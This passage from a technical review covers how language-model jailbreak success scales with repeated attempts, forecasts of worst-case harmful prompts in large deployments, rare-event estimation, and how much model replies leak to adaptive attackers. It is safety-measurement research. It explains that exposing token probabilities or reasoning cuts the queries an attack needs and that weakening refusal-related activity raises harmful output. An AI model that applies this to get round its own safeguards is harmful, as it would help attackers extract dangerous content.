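Biroli also starts from physics, but from the theory of particles that escape over an energy barrier when heat gives them enough of a push. In the model, a barrier stands between a request and a harmful answer, and each attempt uses a randomly varied version of the request. The chance that one answer to one variation is harmful is

p = exp(−A − H/T)

with a limit of 1. A is a fixed barrier that belongs to the request, H is an extra barrier that changes with each variation, and T is the sampling temperature. For a given request, H follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/B, so small extra barriers are common and large ones are rare.

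Five numbers then describe a model under a given attack:

- the average of A over requests, which Biroli calls baseline safety
- the spread of A
- the average of ln B, which measures how susceptible requests are to random variation
- the spread of ln B
- the correlation between A and ln B

Averaged over variations, a request's success probability per attempt is e^(−A) × BT/(1 + BT). With A = 2, B = 0.5 and T = 1, it is about 4.5%.

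Biroli assumes that A and ln B follow normal distributions across requests, which makes ln p approximately normal and p roughly log-normal. This changes the forecast because very resistant requests become scarce much faster than under a Beta distribution. The table compares a log-normal distribution, with a median p of 1% and a standard deviation of 2 for ln p, to a power-law tail of exponent 0.4 that starts from the same point.

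| Threshold for p | Share of requests below it, log-normal | Share of requests below it, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 0.01% | 1.1% | 8% |
| 0.001% | 0.03% | 3% |

Each step leaves about two-fifths of the remaining requests under the power law, but under the log-normal the steps leave a quarter, then a twelfth, then about a fortieth. The failure rate after N attempts is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N, so under the log-normal it also falls by a growing factor, and no single exponent describes it.

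### Does the exponent really drift?

For Qwen2.5 3B, Biroli reports that the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. These two figures make the evidence against a power law look stronger than it is. A Beta distribution also gives a rising exponent at first. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the exponent rises from 0.14 at two attempts to 0.39 at 100 before settling near 0.4. At the upper end of the range of attempts, a handful of very resistant requests already dominated this model's results.

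The larger Qwen2.5 7B gives better evidence. Up to 5,000 attempts, no single request made up more than half of the measured failure rate, and the exponent still kept rising under both of the judges that Biroli used:

| Attempts per request | Exponent, lenient judge | Exponent, strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

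A Beta law would have levelled off in this range unless β were in the hundreds. When Biroli fitted the original power law to the first 100 attempts, the exponent stayed between 0.13 and 0.28.

### Forecasts up to 10,000 attempts

Biroli fitted the barrier model to 100 random variations of each of 400 AdvBench requests and forecast the failure rate for up to 10,000 variations. Biroli then tested the forecasts against a separate run with 10,000 new variations per request, each answered once. The error is the average difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and measured failure rates. An error of 0.09 means the forecast was typically off by a factor of 1.23, and errors of 0.22 and 0.29 mean factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

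| Model and judge | Barrier model | Beta law |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, lenient judge | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, strict judge | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, both judges must agree | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, lenient judge | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, strict judge | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, both judges must agree | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The barrier model was more accurate in all six cases. Errors were smaller with stricter judging partly because fewer requests were jailbroken, so the failure rate varied over a smaller range.

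The barrier model also did better on requests it had not been fitted to. Biroli fitted it to a random half of the requests and forecast the other half. Its errors were between 0.02 and 0.10 in five of the six cases, compared with 0.11 to 0.23 for the Beta law. In the sixth case, the 3B model with the lenient judge, both had large errors, 0.46 and 0.59, because one or two resistant requests determined the late part of the curve in each half.

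Biroli, however, sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, so the fit used 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as the test itself. These were therefore not forecasts from 100 attempts in the sense that Feng and colleagues mean. The experiment shows that the log-normal shape describes these data better than the Beta shape, but not that the barrier model would forecast better if both methods had only 100 answers per request.

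In the long runs, Biroli varied the request by adding random noise to the numbers that represent it inside the model, which an outsider using a commercial system can't do. Random changes to the text itself gave the same general pattern in a smaller experiment, which stopped at 100 variations and did not test the long forecast.

The practical difference between the two laws depends on what a tester wants to know. On the 3B model with the lenient judge, they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Beyond that, the failure rate was under 0.1%, so both laws predicted an ASR of almost 100%. On the 7B model, the two laws diverged within a few hundred attempts.

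### Changing the temperature

The barrier model makes a prediction that the other formulas don't. Temperature should affect the extra barrier H but leave the fixed barrier A unchanged. If A is 2 and H is 1, the model gives these probabilities for a single variation:

| Temperature | p if only H depends on temperature | p if the whole barrier does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
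| 1.5 | 6.9% | 13.5% |

Biroli fitted the model to Qwen2.5 3B at temperature 1 and predicted its behaviour at 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, using 100 requests. Keeping A fixed reduced the error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5 compared with letting the whole barrier depend on temperature. The fitted average of A also stayed nearly constant when Biroli repeated the fit at each temperature.

This is a demanding test because the prediction used no data from the new temperatures. It covers only one small model, though. The Beta law has no temperature term, so a tester would have to measure α and β again for each temperature.

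### What alignment training changed

Biroli compared the base version of Qwen2.5 7B with its aligned version under the same amount of noise. The average of A rose from 0.56 to 2.14, and its spread rose from 0.25 to 1.29. The two barriers together, measured as −ln p for each request, rose from an average of 0.72 to 4.40, which means p for a typical request fell from about 49% to 1.2%.

The increase in spread is more informative about the shape of the curve. In the base model, requests within one standard deviation of the average had p between about 35% and 67%. In the aligned model, the range was 0.2% to 7%, a thirtyfold difference. Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested that ASR curves rise slowly because people who build test sets choose requests of varied difficulty. In this comparison, most of the variation appeared only after alignment training. The base model's results come from 100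 requests and far fewer answers than the aligned model's, but the difference in spread is much larger than the stated uncertainty.

### Evidence from internal activity

If each variation of a request has its own barrier, that barrier might be detectable in the model's internal activity before the answer begins. Biroli trained a simple linear predictor on the activity at the last token of the prompt. On requests held back from training, it explained 69% of the variation in ln p between versions of the same request in Qwen2.5 3B. Across the five models, the best predictors explained between 19% (Gemma 2 9B) and 76% (Llama 3.1 8B) of this variation. In every model, the predictor explained none of the variation at the input layer and the most at 80% to 95% of the network's depth.

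Biroli then altered the random noise so that the predicted barrier moved by about one standard deviation. Raising the barrier cut the share of harmful answers from 5.6% to 2.2%, and lowering it increased the share to 16.4%. Equally large changes in random directions had almost no effect. The size of the response matched the correlation Biroli had measured across ordinary variations, which suggests that the predictor reflects a real cause.

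None of this shows whether the Beta or the log-normal forecast is better. As Biroli acknowledges, when the attacker samples one answer per version of a request, the ASR depends only on each request's average p, not on how p varies between versions. The activations support the part of the model about a single request, but the long-range forecasts depend on how requests differ from one another, and the evidence for that is the fit to the success rates.

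### Is the exponential phase an effect of small test sets?

Biroli disputes that an exponential phase like the one Halder and colleagues report needs a special explanation, because the curve for any finite test set ends in one, as the previous section explained. For a set of R requests, the failure rate is a sum of exponentials:

failure rate = [(1 − p1)^N + (1 − p2)^N + … + (1 − pR)^N] / R

The final phase begins when only the hardest request's term is left. For example, we could start with four requests with p of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and then add a fifth with p of 0.001%.

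| Attempts | Failure rate, four requests | Failure rate, five requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 9.2% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 7.4% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.0009% |

With four requests, the failure rate collapses after 10,000 attempts. Adding a fifth request delays the collapse until after 100,000 attempts, although the model and the attack are unchanged.

Biroli found the same pattern in the data. Random subsets of the 400 requests followed the curve for the full population until their own hardest request dominated, and larger subsets diverged later. For Qwen2.5 3B with the lenient judge, the divergence came at about 110 attempts, which is nearly what the fitted distribution predicts. The barriers had a mean of 3.07 and a spread of 0.55, and the hardest of 400 draws from a normal distribution lies about three standard deviations above the mean. This gives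 a p of 0.9%, so the hardest request should succeed after roughly 110 attempts.

A judge's mistakes can produce the same effect. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, every request appears to have a p of at least 1%, and μ appears to be at least 0.01. On the 20 hardest requests in this experiment, almost all the successes that only the lenient judge flagged were false alarms. With the strict judge, the break did not appear within 10,000 attempts.

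### Does this answer Halder and colleagues?

Biroli's explanation can partly account for why Halder and colleagues saw an exponential with adversarial text and a power law without it. The number of requests does not depend on the attack, but adversarial text raises the p of the hardest request, so the final exponential phase begins sooner. If that p rises from 0.01% to 1%, the phase begins after a few hundred attempts instead of tens of thousands. A tester who stopped at 1,000 attempts would then see an exponential with the text and something like a power law without it, even if a larger test set would have contained much harder requests.

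Larger test sets could distinguish the two explanations. If μ is above zero for every possible request, the break should stay near 1/μ attempts as the tester adds requests. If the break occurs because the test set is finite, it should keep moving to higher numbers of attempts. Biroli tried this only with random noise. According to the paper, attacks that search for adversarial text step by step, including both methods Halder and colleagues used, fall outside the barrier model because their attempts are not independent. Once the search ends and the text is fixed, however, repeated samples of the answer are independent, so the sum of exponentials applies to them too.

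The test may need a very large set of requests. With the barriers Biroli measured for the 3B model, increasing the set from 400 requests to 40,000 would move the expected break only from about 110 attempts to about 220. A wider spread of difficulty, such as the 7B model's, would make the shift easier to see.

Until someone runs that test under adversarial text, the exponential phase is established only for particular test sets, and we won't know whether μ describes requests outside them. A developer forecasting the result on a fixed list should expect an exponential phase either way.

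### Scope and errors

The errors in the table are not directly comparable, because the papers measure them on different scales and use different amounts of data.

| Source | Failure rate after N attempts | Tested on | Forecast range | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | C × N^(−α) | Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, 159 requests | 100 to 1,000 attempts | 1.66 percentage points of ASR |
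| Halder and colleagues | C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN) | Llama and OLMo models and GPT-4.5, AdvBench and other sets | Curve fits only | None given |
| Biroli | Falls with a rising exponent | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, 400 requests | 100 to 10,000 variations | A factor of 1.23 in the failure rate with the lenient judge |

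## Can a small test forecast the most dangerous prompt in a large deployment?

In experiments from 2025, tests of about 1,000 prompts usually forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000 similar prompts to within a factor of ten. Forecasts that missed this range were often far off. The forecasts also depend on the prompts in deployment being of the same kinds as those in the test.

The previous two sections considered an attacker who keeps trying the same request. When a company deploys a model, users send many different prompts, and the model usually answers each one once. The risk then depends on how the elicitation probability varies across prompts, and how high it gets among the n prompts that users send.

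Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in 100,000 prompts on average. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the model's traffic has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, but the chance of at least one failure in a deployment of a million prompts is 99.995%. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day.

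### Three measures of deployment risk

A test that records only whether each answer was harmful wastes information. Two prompts may both get a refusal, although one has an elicitation probability of 1% and the other of one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure the elicitation probability of every test prompt and use the highest values to forecast what will happen at scale. They define three measures of risk for a deployment of n prompts with elicitation probabilities p1 to pn:

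- Worst-query risk is the highest of the n elicitation probabilities.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each prompt once, which is 1 − (1 − p1) × … × (1 − pn).

The measures can give very different results for the same prompts. If one prompt in a set of 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 20% and the rest have 0.01%, the worst-query risk is 20%, the behaviour frequency at a 10% threshold is one in 10,000, and the aggregate risk is 71%. Blocking the one dangerous prompt would reduce the worst-query risk to 0.01%, but the aggregate risk would still be 63%.

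### Deriving the forecast

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem states that, under fairly general conditions, the suitably rescaled maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies to the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

where p is a prompt's elicitation probability. The score is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%. It has no upper limit, so a forecast made in terms of ψ never produces a probability above 1.

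Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ, which statisticians call the survival function. The highest of N independent scores is at most ψ with probability (1 − S(ψ))^N, or roughly exp(−N × S(ψ)) when S(ψ) is small. If the maximum follows a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the same probability is exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

ln S(ψ) = −ψ/β + μ/β − ln N

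For a fixed N this is a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative slope a. One prompt in n scores above the value Q at which S(Q) = 1/n, so −ln n = aQ + b and

Q = −(ln n + b) / a

The formula printed in the 2025 paper has ln n − b, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, who tested the method, give it with the plus sign. Converting back to a probability gives p = exp(−e^(−Q)), or

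−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

This is a power law in the number of different prompts, separate from the one Hughes and colleagues found in the number of attempts per request.

The tester ranks the scores of m test prompts, estimates that a share i/(m + 1) of prompts score above the i-th highest, and fits a line to the ten highest scores. Suppose the line for a test of 1,000 prompts passes through a score of −2.60 at one prompt in 100 and −2.02 at one in 1,000. Then a is about −4 and b is about −15.

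| Number of prompts, n | Score that one prompt in n exceeds | Forecast worst-query risk | Forecast aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.02 | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | −1.45 | 1.4% | 7% |
| 100,000 | −0.87 | 9% | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.30 | 26% | 99.9% |

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. A probability of 10% corresponds to a score of −0.83, and about one prompt in 116,000 would exceed that score. The developer could make all these forecasts without seeing a harmful answer, provided it could measure the very small probabilities of such answers.

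The forecasts are sensitive to the slope, a. If the line still passed through the middle of the ten scores, the forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 prompts would be 23% with a slope of −3 and 4% with a slope of −5, instead of 9%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, had a version of Claude without refusal training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. They measured elicitation probabilities in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They split each request's prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployments. Each deployment therefore contained prompts for only one request, which is simpler than the mixed traffic of a real product.

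The log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to all the test scores, so it depends mainly on ordinary prompts. Errors in the table are average differences between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual values.

| Measure | Gumbel-tail forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
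| Behaviour frequency, error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, error (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and one of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. But 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If these errors and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, even if every forecast in the 72% was off by a full factor of ten.

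The paper's introduction says 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but that figure covers only forecasts from tests of 900 prompts to deployments of 90,000. The 72% covers all combinations of test and deployment size, including tests of only 100 prompts. Larger tests helped: for deployments of 10,000, the average error fell from 2.2 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. The error did not rise steadily with deployment size, but the averages for deployments of 50,000 or more are based on few forecasts, because there were only enough prompts for one split per request.

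### What counted as harm

Most of these results do not measure jailbreaks as a judge would. To test the method cheaply, Jones and colleagues relied on three proxies:

- the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a model's token probabilities give directly
- the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it, which assumes that an attacker can write the start of the model's answer
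- the share of sampled answers that contain the key word anywhere

The worst-query and aggregate errors in the table come from the first proxy. As in the many-shot experiments, the probability of one exact text may be far below the chance of a harmful answer. A forecast could therefore be accurate for that text and still be of little use for estimating how likely a harmful answer is.

The third proxy is closest to an actual jailbreak, and the researchers tested it on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 where harmful answers were especially rare. For deployments of up to 10,000 prompts, the forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the deployment would be no worse than the worst test prompt gave an average error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. When the worst-query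 risk was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was also above 50% three times out of four.

These errors are smaller partly because the task was easier, as the probabilities were much higher and had less room to vary. With 100 answers per prompt, a tester can't tell a probability of 0.1% from zero, and the prompts with the highest measured rates will include some that ranked there by chance. A key word can also appear in a wrong or useless answer.

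### Measuring very small probabilities with fewer samples

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure the elicitation probabilities that such forecasts need with less compute. They first used brute-force sampling to show how much harmful behavior goes undetected when only one answer per request is checked. They gave five open models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, with the original wording, and had a judge model look for harmful answers.

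| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy answer each | At least one in 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Their cheaper method is importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. The tester samples answers from an altered model, Q, that misbehaves more often, and then corrects for the alteration. With k sampled answers to a prompt x, the estimate of the original model P's elicitation probability is

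(1/k) × Σ h(y) × P(y | x) / Q(y | x)

where h(y) is 1 if the judge marks answer y as harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the true probability is 0.0001 and that the altered model makes every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely, so that half its answers are harmful. Among 500 samples, about 250 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000. The estimate is 250/5,000/500, or 0.0001. With 500 samples from the original model, the tester would see no harmful answer 95% of the time.

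Angell and colleagues made the altered model by weakening the internal activity associated with refusal. They could also blend its token probabilities with the original model's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the combination that should give the least noisy estimates. Switching back makes sense if, as Qi and colleagues found, refusal depends mainly on how an answer begins.

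The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. The match is hard to judge below that level. A prompt that produces a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 will produce none in 10,000 samples about 37% of the time, and the researchers left prompts with no brute-force successes out of the comparison. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of about five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of brute-force sampling could confirm.

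Importance sampling can give poor estimates if the altered model rarely gives some type of harmful answer that the original gives. Most estimates will then be too low, and a few will be far too high. A judge's false alarms also set a minimum for the estimates, as they do for the success rates of repeated attempts.

### Forecasts for unseen prompts

Rewording a request can change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement on one prompt is a poor guide to the request as a whole. Angell and colleagues found shifts this large when they had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 samples for 11% of the requests in their original wording and for 61% in the wording with the highest estimated risk.

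They then forecast the worst case among unseen prompts, using 30% of the rewordings as a test and the other 70% as a deployment. Their formula needs no Gumbel assumption. If F(t) is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most t, the chance that the worst of n prompts exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n

For example, if 10 of the roughly 2,300 test prompts exceed t, the chance that at least one of 500 new prompts will exceed it is about 89%. The forecasts closely tracked the actual risk in the deployment set.

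This was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues ran, because the deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and the split was random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both sets. Because the researchers took F(t) directly from the test prompts, the formula assigns zero probability to a deployment prompt more dangerous than the worst one in the test. Forecasting beyond that point requires an assumption about the tail, such as the Gumbel line. Importance sampling could supply the scores for that line.

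### Earlier and later estimation methods

Work on such small probabilities in language models began with a narrower problem, how often a randomly drawn input makes a small model choose one particular next token. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared two ways to estimate this, importance sampling over inputs and extrapolation from the model's internal values. Importance sampling had smaller errors on average. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that for the rarest targets, the search used in importance sampling often finds no input that produces the target, so the estimate is zero.

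Newer methods can estimate much smaller probabilities. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model directly, without needing examples of the rare behaviour. Their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. They chose events whose true probabilities they could check, such as the presence of certain tokens, and used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. It is unclear whether these gains would hold for harmful answers from large models.

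Liu and colleagues sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They pause partway through the answers and make extra copies of those that seem to be heading towards the rare event. Each copy carries a smaller weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Like the other recent methods described here, this one uses the model's internal activity, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial systems.

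### Will deployment bring the same kinds of prompt?

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. A tail probability means little unless we know which prompts it refers to. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often randomly generated prompts made models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The results varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against treating such estimates as rates in real use.

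Past traffic can supply realistic prompts for predicting how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI by having new models answer prompts from conversations with earlier ones. For GPT-5.4, changes in the traffic alone would have made the predicted rates of misbehaviour wrong by a factor of at most 2.5. Differences between the simulation and the live system had a larger effect, and one behaviour occurred at 21 times the predicted rate.

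These were average rates of fairly common behaviours, which the researchers could count directly. As they note, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Traffic that is similar on average can also have a different tail. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two score distributions can be almost identical by KL divergence while the highest scores expected from them differ by any chosen amount. In their construction, adding a new kind of prompt that makes up two in a million of the traffic can raise the highest score expected among a million prompts by 3, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00001 nats. If a prompt with an elicitation probability of 9% rose by 3 in score, its probability would become 89%.

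### Do the ten highest scores represent the tail?

A test may miss the most dangerous prompts even if the traffic doesn't change. If one prompt in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores carry no information about the worst prompts in deployment, and the forecast is too low.

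Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates on real prompts. They took 85,601 prompts that users had sent to a public chatbot, all marked as toxic in the data set, and scored each by the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size with the largest underestimate for each model, the actual worst-query risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

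These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest tests of Jones and colleagues. They also concerned offensive first words rather than jailbreaks. With 5,000 test prompts and a deployment of 50,000, forecasts for a similar score were slightly too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum show that a line through ten scores tends to overshoot even when the tail is straight, because the highest test scores are usually rarer than their rank suggests. This may partly explain why only 34% of the forecasts in the 2025 experiments were too low.

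A tail can also bend downwards. In the earlier mixture example, no prompt could raise the elicitation probability above 60%, so the scores would stop rising at about 0.67, but the fitted line would continue past that value. A test in which every prompt is far below the ceiling would not show the bend.

The 2025 experiments on worst-query risk extrapolated by a factor of 900 at most, from 100 prompts to 90,000. Jones and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to billions of prompts, but going from 1,000 to a billion is a factor of a million, and nobody has checked a forecast over that range. They also propose updating the forecast with live traffic, which would reveal new kinds of prompts as they arrive.

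Such updates would help less against deliberate attackers, because the forecast assumes that prompts are drawn independently, while these attackers use each reply to choose the next prompt. The next section discusses this problem.

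## What changes when the attacker learns from each reply?

When an attacker learns from each reply, the chance of success changes during the attack, so a short test of independent attempts no longer predicts the result of a long attack. Researchers have tried to replace those forecasts by estimating how much each reply reveals or by measuring how much computation the search uses. So far, both approaches describe past attacks better than they predict new ones.

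### Why the formulas for independent attempts fail

Let p_t be the chance that attempt t succeeds, given that all earlier attempts at the same request failed. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_N)

The probability of at least one success in N attempts reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N only if every attempt has the same success probability p. Suppose p starts at 0.1% and the attacker learns enough from each refusal to raise it by a tenth of its current value.

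| Attempts | Success if p stays at 0.1% | Success if p rises by a tenth after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 70% |

A tester who stopped after 10 attempts and assumed a constant p would forecast about 8% for 50 attempts. Learning can also slow an attack down. If the search settles on an approach that doesn't work, p_t may fall towards zero, whereas fresh random attempts would keep their original chance of success.

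Over a whole test set, learning may counteract the selection effect described earlier, in which the average chance of success falls as the easy requests drop out. An ASR@N curve shows only the combined result of the two effects, so its exponent no longer measures how difficulty varies between requests. A curve fitted to attacks without search may not apply to attacks that use it, since Halder and colleagues saw the shape change when they added optimised text.

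The old formula still works for whole searches if the attacker starts each one from scratch. If a complete search succeeds on a request 20% of the time, five independent searches succeed at least once with probability 67%. But estimating the success rate requires data on many complete searches, each of which can take many queries.

### Information in a reply

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) proposes a theory of the attacker's search. In it, Z is everything the attacker sees after one query, including the words of the answer and sometimes the model's token probabilities or written reasoning. T is the property the attacker wants to learn, which for jailbreaks is a yes/no flag for whether the attack succeeded.

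Mutual information measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about T on average. In bits, it is

I(Z;T) = Σ P(z, t) × log2 [P(z, t) / (P(z) × P(t))]

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. Suppose that T is equally likely to be yes or no, and that Z is a hint that matches T 75% of the time. The two matching combinations each have a probability of 0.375 and the two others 0.125, while all four would have 0.25 if the hint were unrelated to T. The mutual information is 0.75 × log2(1.5) + 0.25 × log2(0.5), or about 0.19 bits. A hint that was always right would carry 1 bit, and a coin toss would carry none.

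Kaneko and Baldwin's first theorem says that to bring the probability of failure down to ε, an attacker needs at least

log2(1/ε) / I(Z;T) queries

For an adaptive attack, I(Z;T) here means the most that any single query can leak.

| Leakage per query | Queries for ε = 1% | Queries for ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits | 665 | 1,329 |
| 0.1 bits | 67 | 133 |

According to the formula, leaking ten times as much cuts the attacker's work tenfold, while a hundredfold lower failure rate only doubles it.

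### A flaw in the bound

The bound is wrong as stated. If the hint is always right, one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of seven for an ε of 1%. The bound also fails for unreliable hints. A majority vote over 19 independent hints, each right 75% of the time, is wrong less than 1% of the time, but the formula gives a minimum of 36.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of error to the information available. For a yes/no T, the inequality supports only

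N ≥ [H(T) − h(ε)] / I(Z;T)

where H(T) is the initial uncertainty about T, at most 1 bit, and h(ε) is the uncertainty about an event with probability ε. With 0.01 bits per query and an ε of 1%, this gives at least 92 queries instead of 665. The number still varies inversely with leakage, but it can never exceed 1/I(Z;T), however small ε is.

Learning T is also different from jailbreaking a model. The proof treats T as a fixed unknown that the attacker gradually identifies. In a real attack, success varies from prompt to prompt, and the attacker can often tell from the answer whether a prompt worked. The hard part is finding a prompt that works, which the theorem doesn't model. Elsewhere, Kaneko and Baldwin assume that Z and T are redrawn for each query, but then the attacker could learn nothing about later replies from earlier ones.

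Using a yes/no flag for T also limits how much a reply can leak, because mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about T. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a reply carries at most about 0.011 bits about success, even if the model shows all its internal activity. A reply can leak 0.5 bits only if between 11% and 89% of attempts succeed. Low measured leakage may therefore partly reflect that successes are rare.

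### The test on seven models

Despite these problems, Kaneko and Baldwin found a consistent pattern in their experiments. They tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. Besides jailbreaks, they studied attempts to extract hidden instructions and to recover text a model had been trained to forget. Two of their attacks adapted to the model's replies, one using gradients and the other using a language model to rewrite the prompt. A third only paraphrased the prompt, without using the replies. They allowed up to 2,000 queries.

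Nobody can calculate I(Z;T) directly, because a model has far too many possible replies. The researchers instead trained a neural network to tell real pairs of reply and outcome from mismatched ones. The better the network did this, the higher the estimated leakage. They used three versions of this method, each designed not to exceed the true value, and kept the highest estimate.

If the number of queries is inversely proportional to leakage, a plot of one against the other on log-log axes has a slope of −1. The average slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03 for adaptive attacks, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for the paraphrasing attack. Kaneko and Baldwin report that none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1, although their table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. With about 20 such tests, one p-value this low is unsurprising.

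Attackers needed fewer queries when they saw more of the model's output. Those who saw only the answer needed about 1,000 queries, those who also saw token probabilities needed about 100, and those who saw the full reasoning needed a few dozen. Making the model's answers less random reduced the leakage and raised the number of queries needed, again along a line with a slope close to −1.

These results don't show that the theory predicts how long real attacks take. Even a correct lower bound only rules out attacks faster than the bound, and a real attack might take a thousand times as long. The close match with the line is therefore a stronger finding than the theorem implies, and the faulty proof can't explain it. The setup also partly guaranteed the contrast with paraphrasing, because that attack ignores token probabilities and can't speed up when the model reveals them.

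Estimating leakage also requires examples of both successful and failed attacks, so a developer would have to attack a model before calculating how hard it is to attack. A better test would estimate leakage from a small sample on a new model and record the predicted number of queries before running the full attack.

Visible reasoning can be a problem even if the attacker learns nothing from it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open reasoning models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning hardly changed how often the models refused harmful requests in their final answers. But the share of reasoning free of harmful content fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning grew longer. Each additional token is another chance for harmful text to appear, much as each additional attempt is another chance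 for an attacker to succeed.

### Measuring attacks by computation

Counting queries treats all attack steps as equal, although some need far more computation than others. Running a language model takes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs, basic arithmetic steps) per parameter for each token. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) used this estimate to compare three attacks on ten models. The table gives the average computation used per request, in trillions of FLOPs, by the time an attack had succeeded on half of HarmBench's 200 standard requests.

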